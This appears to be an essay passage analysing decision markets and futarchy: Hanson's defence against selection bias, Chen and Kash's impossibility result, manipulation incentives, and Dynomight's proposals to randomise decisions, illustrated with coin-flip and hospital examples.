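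In that example, the prices are right by the time the market closes, but in the other, the market might close first. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that it closes and a 1 in 30 chance that someone reveals the truth about coin B. Until the truth is revealed, a contract on coin B is worth about 74 cents, so if the market closes before then, coin B is flipped even though it is the worse coin. The error can be much larger than one percentage point. If coin B had only a 45% chance of heads, its contract would still be worth 62 cents, more than coin A's.

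Hanson agrees that the prices in both examples are badly biased. He attributes this to traders setting a price before new information appears, which someone then uses to decide. He proposes letting people with inside information trade and announcing the time of the decision just before it happens. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. *Decision Selection Bias* states more generally that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect.

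This is a good answer to the charge of confounding, but a market that always adopts the policy with the best price still has the problem Othman and Sandholm identified. Chen and Kash note that their impossibility result also covers such markets. Suppose the hospital runs one and pays each trader according to how much their price change improves the log score. The current prices imply 50% survival with the operation and 45% without it, and the last trader knows that the second figure should be 10%. Correcting only that figure earns nothing, because the hospital will operate and cancel the bets on not operating. If the trader also pushes the first figure down to 5%, the hospital won't operate. The correction then earns 0.29 on average, and the trader loses nothing on the false price because the bets on operating are cancelled.

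Random decisions deal with both problems, and both sides accept them in principle. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 19 of the 20 results, everyone gets their money back and the institution decides however it likes, with or without using the prices. On the remaining result, the bets count and a coin flip decides. Dynomight also suggests occasionally taking the option the market disfavours, with larger stakes when that happens, which is the same as dividing the score by the option's chance of being chosen. With a 1% chance of flipping the disfavoured coin and stakes multiplied by 100, a contract on coin B is worth 59 cents again, but a trader who paid 59 cents could lose $59.

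Chen and Kash's rule rewards a single adviser for causal knowledge even if the decision-maker takes the best-looking option 99% of the time, as long as the adviser cares only about the score. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a post from January 2026, therefore goes too far in claiming that no payout can both reward traders for causal knowledge and let anyone act on it. The post has a better case when wealthy traders care about the policy itself, because they may be willing to lose money to change it.

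Hanson is right that the flaw is minor for an institution that can randomise, such as a company testing many small changes. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests cancelling a few planned changes at random, which is easier than imposing unplanned ones. Without randomising, Hanson's argument requires that prices reflect everything that affects the decision when it is made, and that traders can't profit from steering it. The critics' objection holds if even one relevant fact reaches the decision-maker but not the price. That condition is easily met in most public markets on wars, elections and dismissals, where leaders know things that traders don't and nobody has promised to follow the price. Dynomight doesn't want such decisions randomised, and gives the example of a NATO no-fly zone.
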